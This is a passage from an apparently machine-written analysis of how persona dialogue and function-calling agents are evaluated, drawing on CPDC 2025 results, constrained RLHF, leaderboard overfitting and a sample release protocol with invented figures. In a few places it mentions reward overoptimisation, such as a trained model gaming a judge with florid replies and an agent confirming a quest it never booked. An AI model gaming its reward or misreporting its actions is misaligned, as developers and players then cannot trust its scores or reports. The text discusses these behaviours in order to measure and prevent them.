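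Several benchmarks from 2026 use such rules. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a model passes a task only if its final response meets every condition set during the conversation, such as keeping the persona of a tour guide. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests voice agents on phone calls and counts a call as a success only if the agent passes every check, including whether what it said matches what the lookup returned. This would catch an agent that confirms a quest without signing the player up.

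*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) shows that a joint check can catch many failures that a conversation rating misses. Its agents negotiate with a partner and record a plan, which must be workable and match what the two agreed. Of the conversations that a judge rated at least 8 for reaching the goal, 36% failed this check. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher goal rating than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 to 9.54), but it succeeded in 52% of tasks, while Gemini succeeded in 82.5%.

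The main drawback of strict rules is that they can give nearly every model a zero. Liang and colleagues count a multi-turn conversation as correct only if the agent makes the right number of calls and gets every function name right. Seven of their eight models scored 0%, and Qwen3-32B scored 8.3%. When they gave credit for the share of function names that were right, the same models scored between 15.0% and 39.4%. Qwen3-32B's lead under the strict rule may mean little, since the published percentages would fit a test of 36 conversations, where 8.3% would be three conversations.

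The original Qwen3-8B and the version trained by Liang and colleagues both had a strict score of zero, so the score did not show that training had improved the model. Liang and colleagues looked at 30 of the conversations to see how long each model went without a mistake. Only 3.3% of the original model's conversations were still correct after two turns, compared with 50% after training.

A strict score that requires every call to be correct falls quickly as conversations get longer. If an agent gets each call right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes all n calls correctly with probability qⁿ. Over 20 calls, raising q from 0.80 to 0.90 lifts the success rate only from 1% to 12%, but raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the rate from 36% to 82%. A strict score therefore separates strong agents well but is a poor guide for improving weak ones.

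Adding persona makes this worse because the judge also makes mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails one good reply in ten, an agent that plays its part perfectly over seven replies passes only 48% of the time. An organiser could apply the joint rule to each turn instead of the whole dialogue, or publish a partial score next to the strict one. *ComplexIF* reports the share of individual conditions that a model meets alongside its strict score.

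### Systems that no other system beats

The last rule needs no weights or thresholds. It removes a system if another does at least as well on both abilities and better on one. The remaining systems form the Pareto frontier. Of the four real systems, only the untrained Qwen3-14B is removed, because the rule-based prompt beats it on both tasks. The trained Qwen3-14B stays because it has the best Task 1 score, and the improved role prompt stays because it has the best Task 2 score.

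Keeping every system that no other system beats on all measures makes the trade-off visible and leaves the choice to the studio. But it rarely produces a single winner, and it keeps extreme specialists, such as the invented agent with scores of 0.90 and 0.30. It also works badly with many measures. If ten systems have independent scores, on average about three are unbeaten on two measures and about seven on four.

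Noise can also keep a system from being eliminated. The trained Qwen3-14B leads the rule-based prompt by only 0.005 on Task 1, and the improved role prompt leads the rule-based prompt by only 0.006 on Task 2. If the organiser ignored differences below 0.01, only the rule-based prompt would remain.

### Training with a minimum for one ability

Developers can build a floor into training as well. Instead of adding a function-call reward and a dialogue reward, they maximise one subject to a minimum for the other:

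maximise E[r_f] subject to E[r_d] ≥ θ,

where r_f is the function-call reward, r_d the dialogue reward and θ the floor. A common method turns this into a weighted sum, r_f + μr_d, and adjusts the weight μ during training:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(θ − average r_d)),

where η sets the size of each step. While dialogue is below the floor, its weight rises. Once dialogue is above the floor, the weight falls and the training can concentrate on function calls. The developer chooses the dialogue quality and the algorithm finds the weight, which is useful because fixed weights can have unpredictable effects.

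Constrained optimisation is much older than language models, but its use with several reward models at once goes back to *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023). They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with the real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. As either reward went up, a separate evaluation score first rose and then fell, so they set each reward's threshold at the point where that score began to fall.

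Moskovitz and colleagues tried three kinds of constraint. Two kept the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2 while requiring both rewards either to match their thresholds exactly or to reach at least that level. Both did better than ordinary training with fixed weights. The exact version did slightly better than the minimum version, perhaps because the minimum let the intent reward keep rising past the useful point. The third, which maximised the rewards but capped them, did less well. Thresholds 10% too high or too low also gave worse results.

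This matters for persona dialogue because a minimum score keeps a model from neglecting an ability but doesn't stop it from gaming the measure. Huang and colleagues' model could have met a minimum on their private judge's score with the same florid replies. A cap or an exact target might have stopped the training earlier, but finding the right value requires an independent measure, and the team had few leaderboard submissions to use for this. The evidence from GPT-2 is also limited because the evaluation score averaged other automatic text metrics and didn't include human ratings.

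Later work has mostly dealt with the method's stability. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented it with a language model as the reward. The weights stayed high for too long after the model had met the constraint, so the researchers changed how the method limits them. They used only one reward model, so the experiment doesn't test a conflict between two abilities.

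Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that the theory guarantees good behaviour only for the average of the models produced during training, not for the final one that a developer would release. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) makes the same objection and replaces the adjustable weight with a fixed penalty applied only when the model breaks the constraint. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the adjustable weights and aims to prove convergence for the final model. Both papers mainly address safety, where the conflict is typically between helpful and harmless answers. None of the CPDC teams reports training with a constraint.

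A minimum for the average dialogue reward also lets good conversations compensate for bad ones. A shopkeeper who is excellent with nine players and insults the tenth may still meet it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes newer methods that constrain the whole distribution of outcomes or require the limit to hold with high confidence. Only a constraint on the distribution addresses this problem, because an average can meet the minimum with high confidence and still include some terrible conversations.

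## Hidden tests, second metrics and human judges

A minimum dialogue score protects dialogue quality only if the score still reflects that quality. Huang and colleagues could tell that their private judge's scores were misleading only because they hadn't trained on the official score. Any check stops being useful for this once developers optimise for it, even if they never see the test conversations.

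### How a hidden test wears out

Picking the best-scoring version is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a team submits 37 equally good versions of its agent, one for each day of Round 2, and each score has a standard error of 0.01. On average, the best score will be about 0.021 above that version's true quality, and the team will enter that version in the final. AIcrowd's official rules allowed up to ten submissions a day, subject to change. At that rate, the gap would be about 0.029.

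A developer can also combine the feedback from many submissions. Allouah and Duchi (2026, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*) submitted thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two language models, then used the leaderboard's feedback to merge the rules by majority vote. They tried this on four benchmarks. When the leaderboard showed only new record averages, the merged rule ranked first on the hidden test but not on fresh questions in 49% of trials. When it showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had beaten on all tasks, this happened in 95% of trials.

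Publishing component scores therefore gives developers more to exploit, though the added risk should be small with only two scores. Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a small fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With many criteria, it may have to grow with the square root. Ignoring constants, going from 37 submissions to 370 would require a test set about 1.6 times as large under logarithmic growth and 3.2 times as large under square-root growth. Their attacks used at least 2,048 submissions and five to ten criteria, far more than a CPDC team had.

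Ordinary use of leaderboards seems to do less damage. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reviews the best-known replications in image recognition, where accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on new test sets. Most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images rather than from years of reusing the old ones.

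One explanation is that developers mostly respond to clear improvements, which are more likely to be real than small ones. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examines a single contest entry whose public score came from 103 images. Changes that moved the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to hold up on the private images, and smaller ones did not. A public gain of 0.003 had only a 60 to 70% chance of reflecting a real improvement. The threshold applies only to that contest, but many of the prompt changes in CPDC 2025 also moved scores by a few thousandths.

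Using a small test for a long time is even riskier. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk.

### New conversations and a second metric

AIcrowd's first safeguard was to change the test conversations. The rules divide the evaluation data into three parts. Teams saw their scores on one part in Round 1 and on another in Round 2, and the final ranking was to use the full hidden set, including the part on which teams had not seen scores. Because the parts that teams had already tuned on still counted, the new data would reduce the effect of any overfitting but not eliminate it.

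AIcrowd's *Round 2 is now live!* announced more varied game worlds and more functions for the second round. This tests whether an agent can cope with a new setting, but it makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. Wang and colleagues scored 0.682 on Task 1 in Round 1 and 0.655 in Round 2, after further work on their system. Their score may have fallen because the Round 2 conversations were harder.

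The second safeguard, combining BLEURT with an LLM judge, followed problems with the metrics in 2023. AIcrowd's *Updates to Task 1 Metrics* explains that the organisers compared that year's leaderboard metrics, Word F1 and BLEU, with human ratings partway through the contest. Neither metric reflected the quality of the entries, so the organisers switched to an LLM judge based on GPT-3.5. One participant objected that this judge would favour entries built on GPT-3.5, which were then leading the board. An organiser replied that it had no natural reason to, and that GPT-3.5's scores had matched human ratings best on a blindly chosen set of conversations.

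The 2025 pairing of BLEURT with a judge was meant to keep the leaderboard in line with human judgement as teams improved. Copying the reference style may raise the BLEURT score without raising the judge's score.

This makes gaming harder, but it is not an independent check, because both metrics were part of the target and a team could search for whatever raised their average. A fluent reply with one wrong price might also lose little on either metric.

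AIcrowd used results from the warm-up round and Round 1 to confirm that BLEURT scores correlated with human ratings. Teams did their most intensive optimisation afterwards, in Round 2. If the correlation weakened then, only the human evaluation at the end could have revealed it.

### What the human raters compared

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) describes a persona contest whose organisers tested chatbots on hidden data, with paid crowd workers, and in live chats with volunteers. They awarded the grand prize based on the human evaluations.

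CPDC 2025 ran a round robin of 28 pairings among the eight teams with the best automatic scores on each leaderboard for Task 2 and Task 3. In each pairing, raters compared dialogue samples of 7 to 10 turns from the two teams. Three raters judged response quality, which covered fluency, naturalness, fit with the conversation and consistency with the character's traits. Two others judged knowledge consistency, meaning whether the agent made things up or got items, quests, the time or the weather wrong. Each panel recorded one win, loss or tie per dialogue.

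Human raters did not evaluate Task 1, and for Task 3 they compared only the finalists' Task 2 dialogues. So they never assessed how an agent reported lookup results.

In Task 2, the order of the finalists depended on the sum of their two human ranks. AIcrowd published the top three in each track:

| Task 2 team | Automatic score | Response rank | Knowledge rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU: budai | 0.618 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
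| GPU: Wang and colleagues | 0.619 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| GPU: test_team | 0.597 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| API: Huang and colleagues | 0.626 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| API: Lee-lab | 0.621 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| API: Buakhaw and colleagues | 0.623 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Within each track, the human ranking differs from the automatic one only where two teams were within 0.002 of each other. Buakhaw and colleagues placed first for response quality but seventh, second to last, for knowledge, a difference that their automatic score of 0.623 did not show.

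The team's plainer role-play may explain the first place, and it should also have reduced invented details. But their best prompt left out the description of the game world, and the raters who scored knowledge checked whether responses were consistent with that kind of information. If the team used this prompt in the final, leaving out the description could have lowered its rank by several places.

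### Where people and the automatic scores disagreed

For Task 3, AIcrowd added each team's rank on the automatic Task 1 score to its rank with human judges:

| Task 3 team | Automatic score | Task 1 rank | Human dialogue rank | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU: Wang and colleagues | 0.628 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPU: Nuriyev | 0.626 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| GPU: Huang and colleagues | 0.600 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| API: nicholas_liu | 0.599 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
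| API: Buakhaw and colleagues | 0.590 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| API: Huang and colleagues | 0.599 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

In the GPU track, human judges ranked the dialogue in the exact reverse of the automatic order. In the API track, two teams tied on the automatic score, but human judges put one first and the other fourth.

The reversed order is weak evidence that the two ranks are related. Three teams come out in reverse order by chance one time in six. The published teams are also those with the lowest sums of ranks, so a team that came fifth on function calls could make the list only with an excellent dialogue rank. Among the top three, a better rank on one task will therefore tend to go with a worse rank on the other, even if the two are unrelated among all eight finalists.

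The automatic score in the table also includes function calls, which the raters did not judge. A team's Task 2 (dialogue) score can be calculated from its Task 3 and Task 1 scores if it entered the same agent for both. This gives 0.620 for Nuriyev and 0.616 for Wang and colleagues, the same order as the human ranking. In the API track, it gives 0.626 for Huang and colleagues, 0.623 for nicholas_liu and 0.617 for Buakhaw and colleagues, but human judges ranked Huang and colleagues behind the other two. The automatic and human rankings in that track therefore differ on dialogue itself, though the automatic scores are close.

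The human ranks were not very stable either. An organiser confirmed to Nuriyev that Task 2 and Task 3 had separate round robins with the same method. In the API track, Huang and colleagues beat Buakhaw and colleagues in the Task 2 round robin but lost to them in Task 3's. Huang and colleagues came first in one contest and fourth in the other, probably with the same agent, since their automatic dialogue score was 0.626 in both.

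Some of that may be due to different opponents, and the rest to chance. AIcrowd did not publish the number of dialogues per pairing. If there were ten, each team would have had 70 comparisons, and an average team's win rate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That would be enough to move the team several places if the finalists were close.

A human evaluation can hide a difference in persona as easily as an automatic one if the organiser adds up the criteria. In 2023, one entry received 4.62 from the LLM judge and a human total of 100, while another, AIcrowd's *Submission #252069*, received 4.57 and 107. AIcrowd doesn't explain the units, but if higher is better, people preferred the entry that the LLM judge scored lower. Each human total is the sum of five criteria, and the entry with the lower total had the higher persona figure, 35 against 26.

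### Adding up ranks

The one clear advantage of ranks over raw scores is that they give function calls and dialogue equal effective weights, because both sets of ranks have the same spread among the same eight teams. Under the automatic average, the effective weights were usually unequal.

But ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. In the API track, the top three Task 1 scores were 0.575, 0.572 and 0.563, so gaps of 0.003 and 0.009 each counted as one place.

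A team's sum of ranks also depends on which other teams enter. If the unnamed team that human judges ranked third in Task 3 of the API track had not entered, Huang and colleagues would have moved up to third for dialogue and tied with Buakhaw and colleagues at a rank sum of 5. The Task 1 tie-break would then have given Huang and colleagues second prize ($2,000) instead of third ($1,000), with no change to either team's agent.

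First place in the GPU track depended just as much on which other teams entered. If two more teams had entered with dialogue that raters ranked between Nuriyev's and Wang and colleagues', but with poor function calls, Wang and colleagues' sum would have risen to 6 and Nuriyev would have won with 5.

One place gained in dialogue makes up for one place lost in function calls. Huang and colleagues won a prize in the GPU track while ranking fifth on Task 1. That may be fair, but a studio that needs both abilities would still have to look at the two ranks separately.

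The human stage could only reorder the eight teams that the automatic scores had selected. If an agent's dialogue would have pleased people but scored badly with BLEURT and the judge, no rater saw it. For Task 3 the screening used the full composite, so weak function calls could also keep good dialogue from the raters. An organiser could reduce this problem by giving one or two of the eight places to teams drawn at random from further down the ranking. These teams would rarely win, but they would help show how well the automatic scores match human judgement beyond the top few teams.

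People also make clerical mistakes. According to AIcrowd's *An update on Task 1 API Track Winners*, an error in compiling the results invalidated the first announcement of winners, and AIcrowd had to issue new standings.

### Public and final scores

Four teams published Round 2 or online scores that one can set against the final results:

| Team | Task 1, public → final | Task 2, public → final |
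|---|---|---|
| Nuriyev (GPU) | 0.664 → 0.632 | 0.613 → 0.620 (worked out from Task 3) |
| Wang and colleagues (GPU) | 0.655 → 0.640 | 0.615 → 0.619 |
| Buakhaw and colleagues (API) | 0.587 → 0.563 | 0.615 → 0.623 |
| Huang and colleagues (API) | 0.55 → 0.572 | 0.62 → 0.626 |

Nuriyev's drop on Task 1 may understate the difference between familiar and unfamiliar conversations. If the final score covered all three parts of the hidden set and they were equal in size, a third of it came from the part he could see in Round 2. In that case, he averaged 0.616 on the other two parts, 0.048 below his public score.

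There are several possible explanations for the changes:

- **Selection.** Each team had kept the versions that did best on the visible conversations, so part of their lead was luck.
- **Fitting to the visible conversations.** Rules or code written to fix mistakes there may not have helped elsewhere.
- **Different conversations.** The full set may have been harder for function calls and slightly easier for dialogue.
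- **A different run or agent.** Teams chose their final submissions in early July, and a thread on the forum of AIcrowd mentions a rerun later that month. Language models don't always give the same answer twice, and a slow reply can miss the time limit.

All four Task 2 scores rose, by 0.004 to 0.008, although selection and overfitting should have lowered them too. The teams' systems were very different, so the similar rise suggests that the conversations were slightly easier. The Task 1 changes range from a fall of 0.032 to a rise of about 0.02, so a common shift in difficulty can't explain them all. Huang and colleagues' score may have risen only because they entered a better version than the one in their report.

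The organisers could have separated these effects by running their own unchanged starter agent on both sets. If its Task 1 score had dropped by 0.015, for example, about half of Nuriyev's fall would have come from harder conversations. AIcrowd published no such comparison.

### Measuring persona through actions

The CPDC tests check persona only in an agent's dialogue. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), released in October, scores whether the agent's choices while completing an errand fit the person it is playing. It treats completing the errand as a baseline expectation.

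In one task, the agent has to order dinner as a person whose long profile includes being vegan. The task itself never mentions veganism. In one version, the agent orders on a mock restaurant website, and a program checks the final order for animal products. The same task also appears as a questionnaire, as a chat in which the other party keeps suggesting fish or meat, and in a desktop app. The benchmark has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits, and programs carry out nearly four fifths of the checks, so an agent can't gain much by impressing a judge.

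Before accepting a task, the team asked whether an agent could pass it without using the persona. Random answers to the dinner questionnaire would pass 12.5% of the time. Reviewers sent back about half of the 3,882 candidate tasks at least once. CPDC's organisers could have used the same check to see how much of the dialogue score a polite agent would get without a persona.

Among the best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%. These averages hid inconsistency across settings. On 140 matched scenarios, Astra passed 119 as questionnaires and 120 as chats, but it passed 13 only as questionnaires and 14 only as chats. It passed just 64.3% of the scenarios in all four settings.

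Some of those 27 changes are noise. When the team ran two other GPT-6 models three times, the pass rate for each setting varied with a standard deviation of at most 2 points. Results on individual tasks were much less stable, especially in chat. A developer comparing two versions of an agent can therefore trust a change in the average over several hundred tasks much more than a change on any one task.

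The isolation isn't perfect, because in the desktop app an agent that clicks on the wrong dish fails the persona check even if it had chosen the right one. *AgentPersonaBench* also has agents stand in for ordinary users, and it doesn't measure whether a character sounds right. A game studio could use the method for characters whose traits affect their decisions, such as a merchant who refuses to sell poison.

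### A protocol for releasing a new version

Suppose a game studio wants to replace version 1 of its shopkeeper character with version 2, which has had more training on function calls. The following procedure combines the safeguards above. The test results are invented.

1. **Set the conditions before testing.** The studio writes down how much loss it would accept in each ability and keeps version 1 as the fixed point of comparison for later releases too.

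2. **Divide the conversations into three sets.** Developers may use the development set freely. A release set stays hidden, and a reserve replaces it if it leaks or wears out. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has this structure and treats a public score far ahead of the hidden one as a sign that a model has trained on the public questions. Here, 1,000 hidden dialogues include small talk, lookups, sales and turns that mix them.

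3. **Run controls.** The studio runs version 1 twice to see how much its scores vary. It also runs an agent that never calls a function and one with no persona. If either control does well on the ability it lacks, the studio repairs the test before going on.

4. **Score each ability separately.** A program checks whether the player got the right item, price or quest. The usual metrics rate the dialogue, and a separate check that developers have never optimised counts replies with false statements about the game.

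5. **Ask people.** Raters compare 300 pairs of dialogues without knowing which version is which, and the dialogues include replies that follow a lookup. The studio would accept a true win rate as low as 40%. To show that version 2 is above that, it has to win about 135 of the 300, leaving out ties. An equally good version would pass about 96% of the time.

6. **Require every condition.** No gain makes up for a failed condition.

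| Check | Version 1 | Version 2 | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's request carried out | 71% | 78% | A rise of more than 2.4 points | Pass |
| Automatic dialogue score | 0.595 | 0.590 | At least 0.587 | Pass |
| Replies with a false statement | 4% | 9% | At most 5% | Fail |
| Wins with human raters | | 158 of 300 | At least 135 | Pass |

The 2.4 points allow for chance if the two versions get different results on 15% of the requests. The dialogue floor comes from the earlier calculation for 1,000 shared dialogues.

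The studio keeps version 1 because version 2 misinforms players more than twice as often. Version 2 completes more requests, and people like talking to it slightly more, so an average of the four results would probably favour it. Raters who judge how natural a reply sounds may not notice the misinformation, much as Buakhaw and colleagues' agent could come first for its responses and seventh for its knowledge.

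7. **Reveal as little as possible.** The developers learn that version 2 failed on false statements, but not in which dialogues. They look for the cause in the development set, where they might find that the shopkeeper quotes attack values it never looked up. Telling them more would speed up the repair but turn the release set into another development set.

8. **Limit the retries.** Even a good version can fail by chance. If four independent conditions each wrongly fail 5% of good versions, about 19% of good versions will fail at least one. The studio can allow one retest, on fresh conversations, if it decided on this in advance. After a few candidates, it moves to the reserve set and writes new conversations to refill it.

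9. **Keep checking after release.** Players will ask for things that nobody put in the tests. Each month, raters read a random sample of real conversations, with the players' permission, and the studio compares their ratings with the automatic scores. If the two begin to drift apart, it replaces the metric before developers spend another round improving it.
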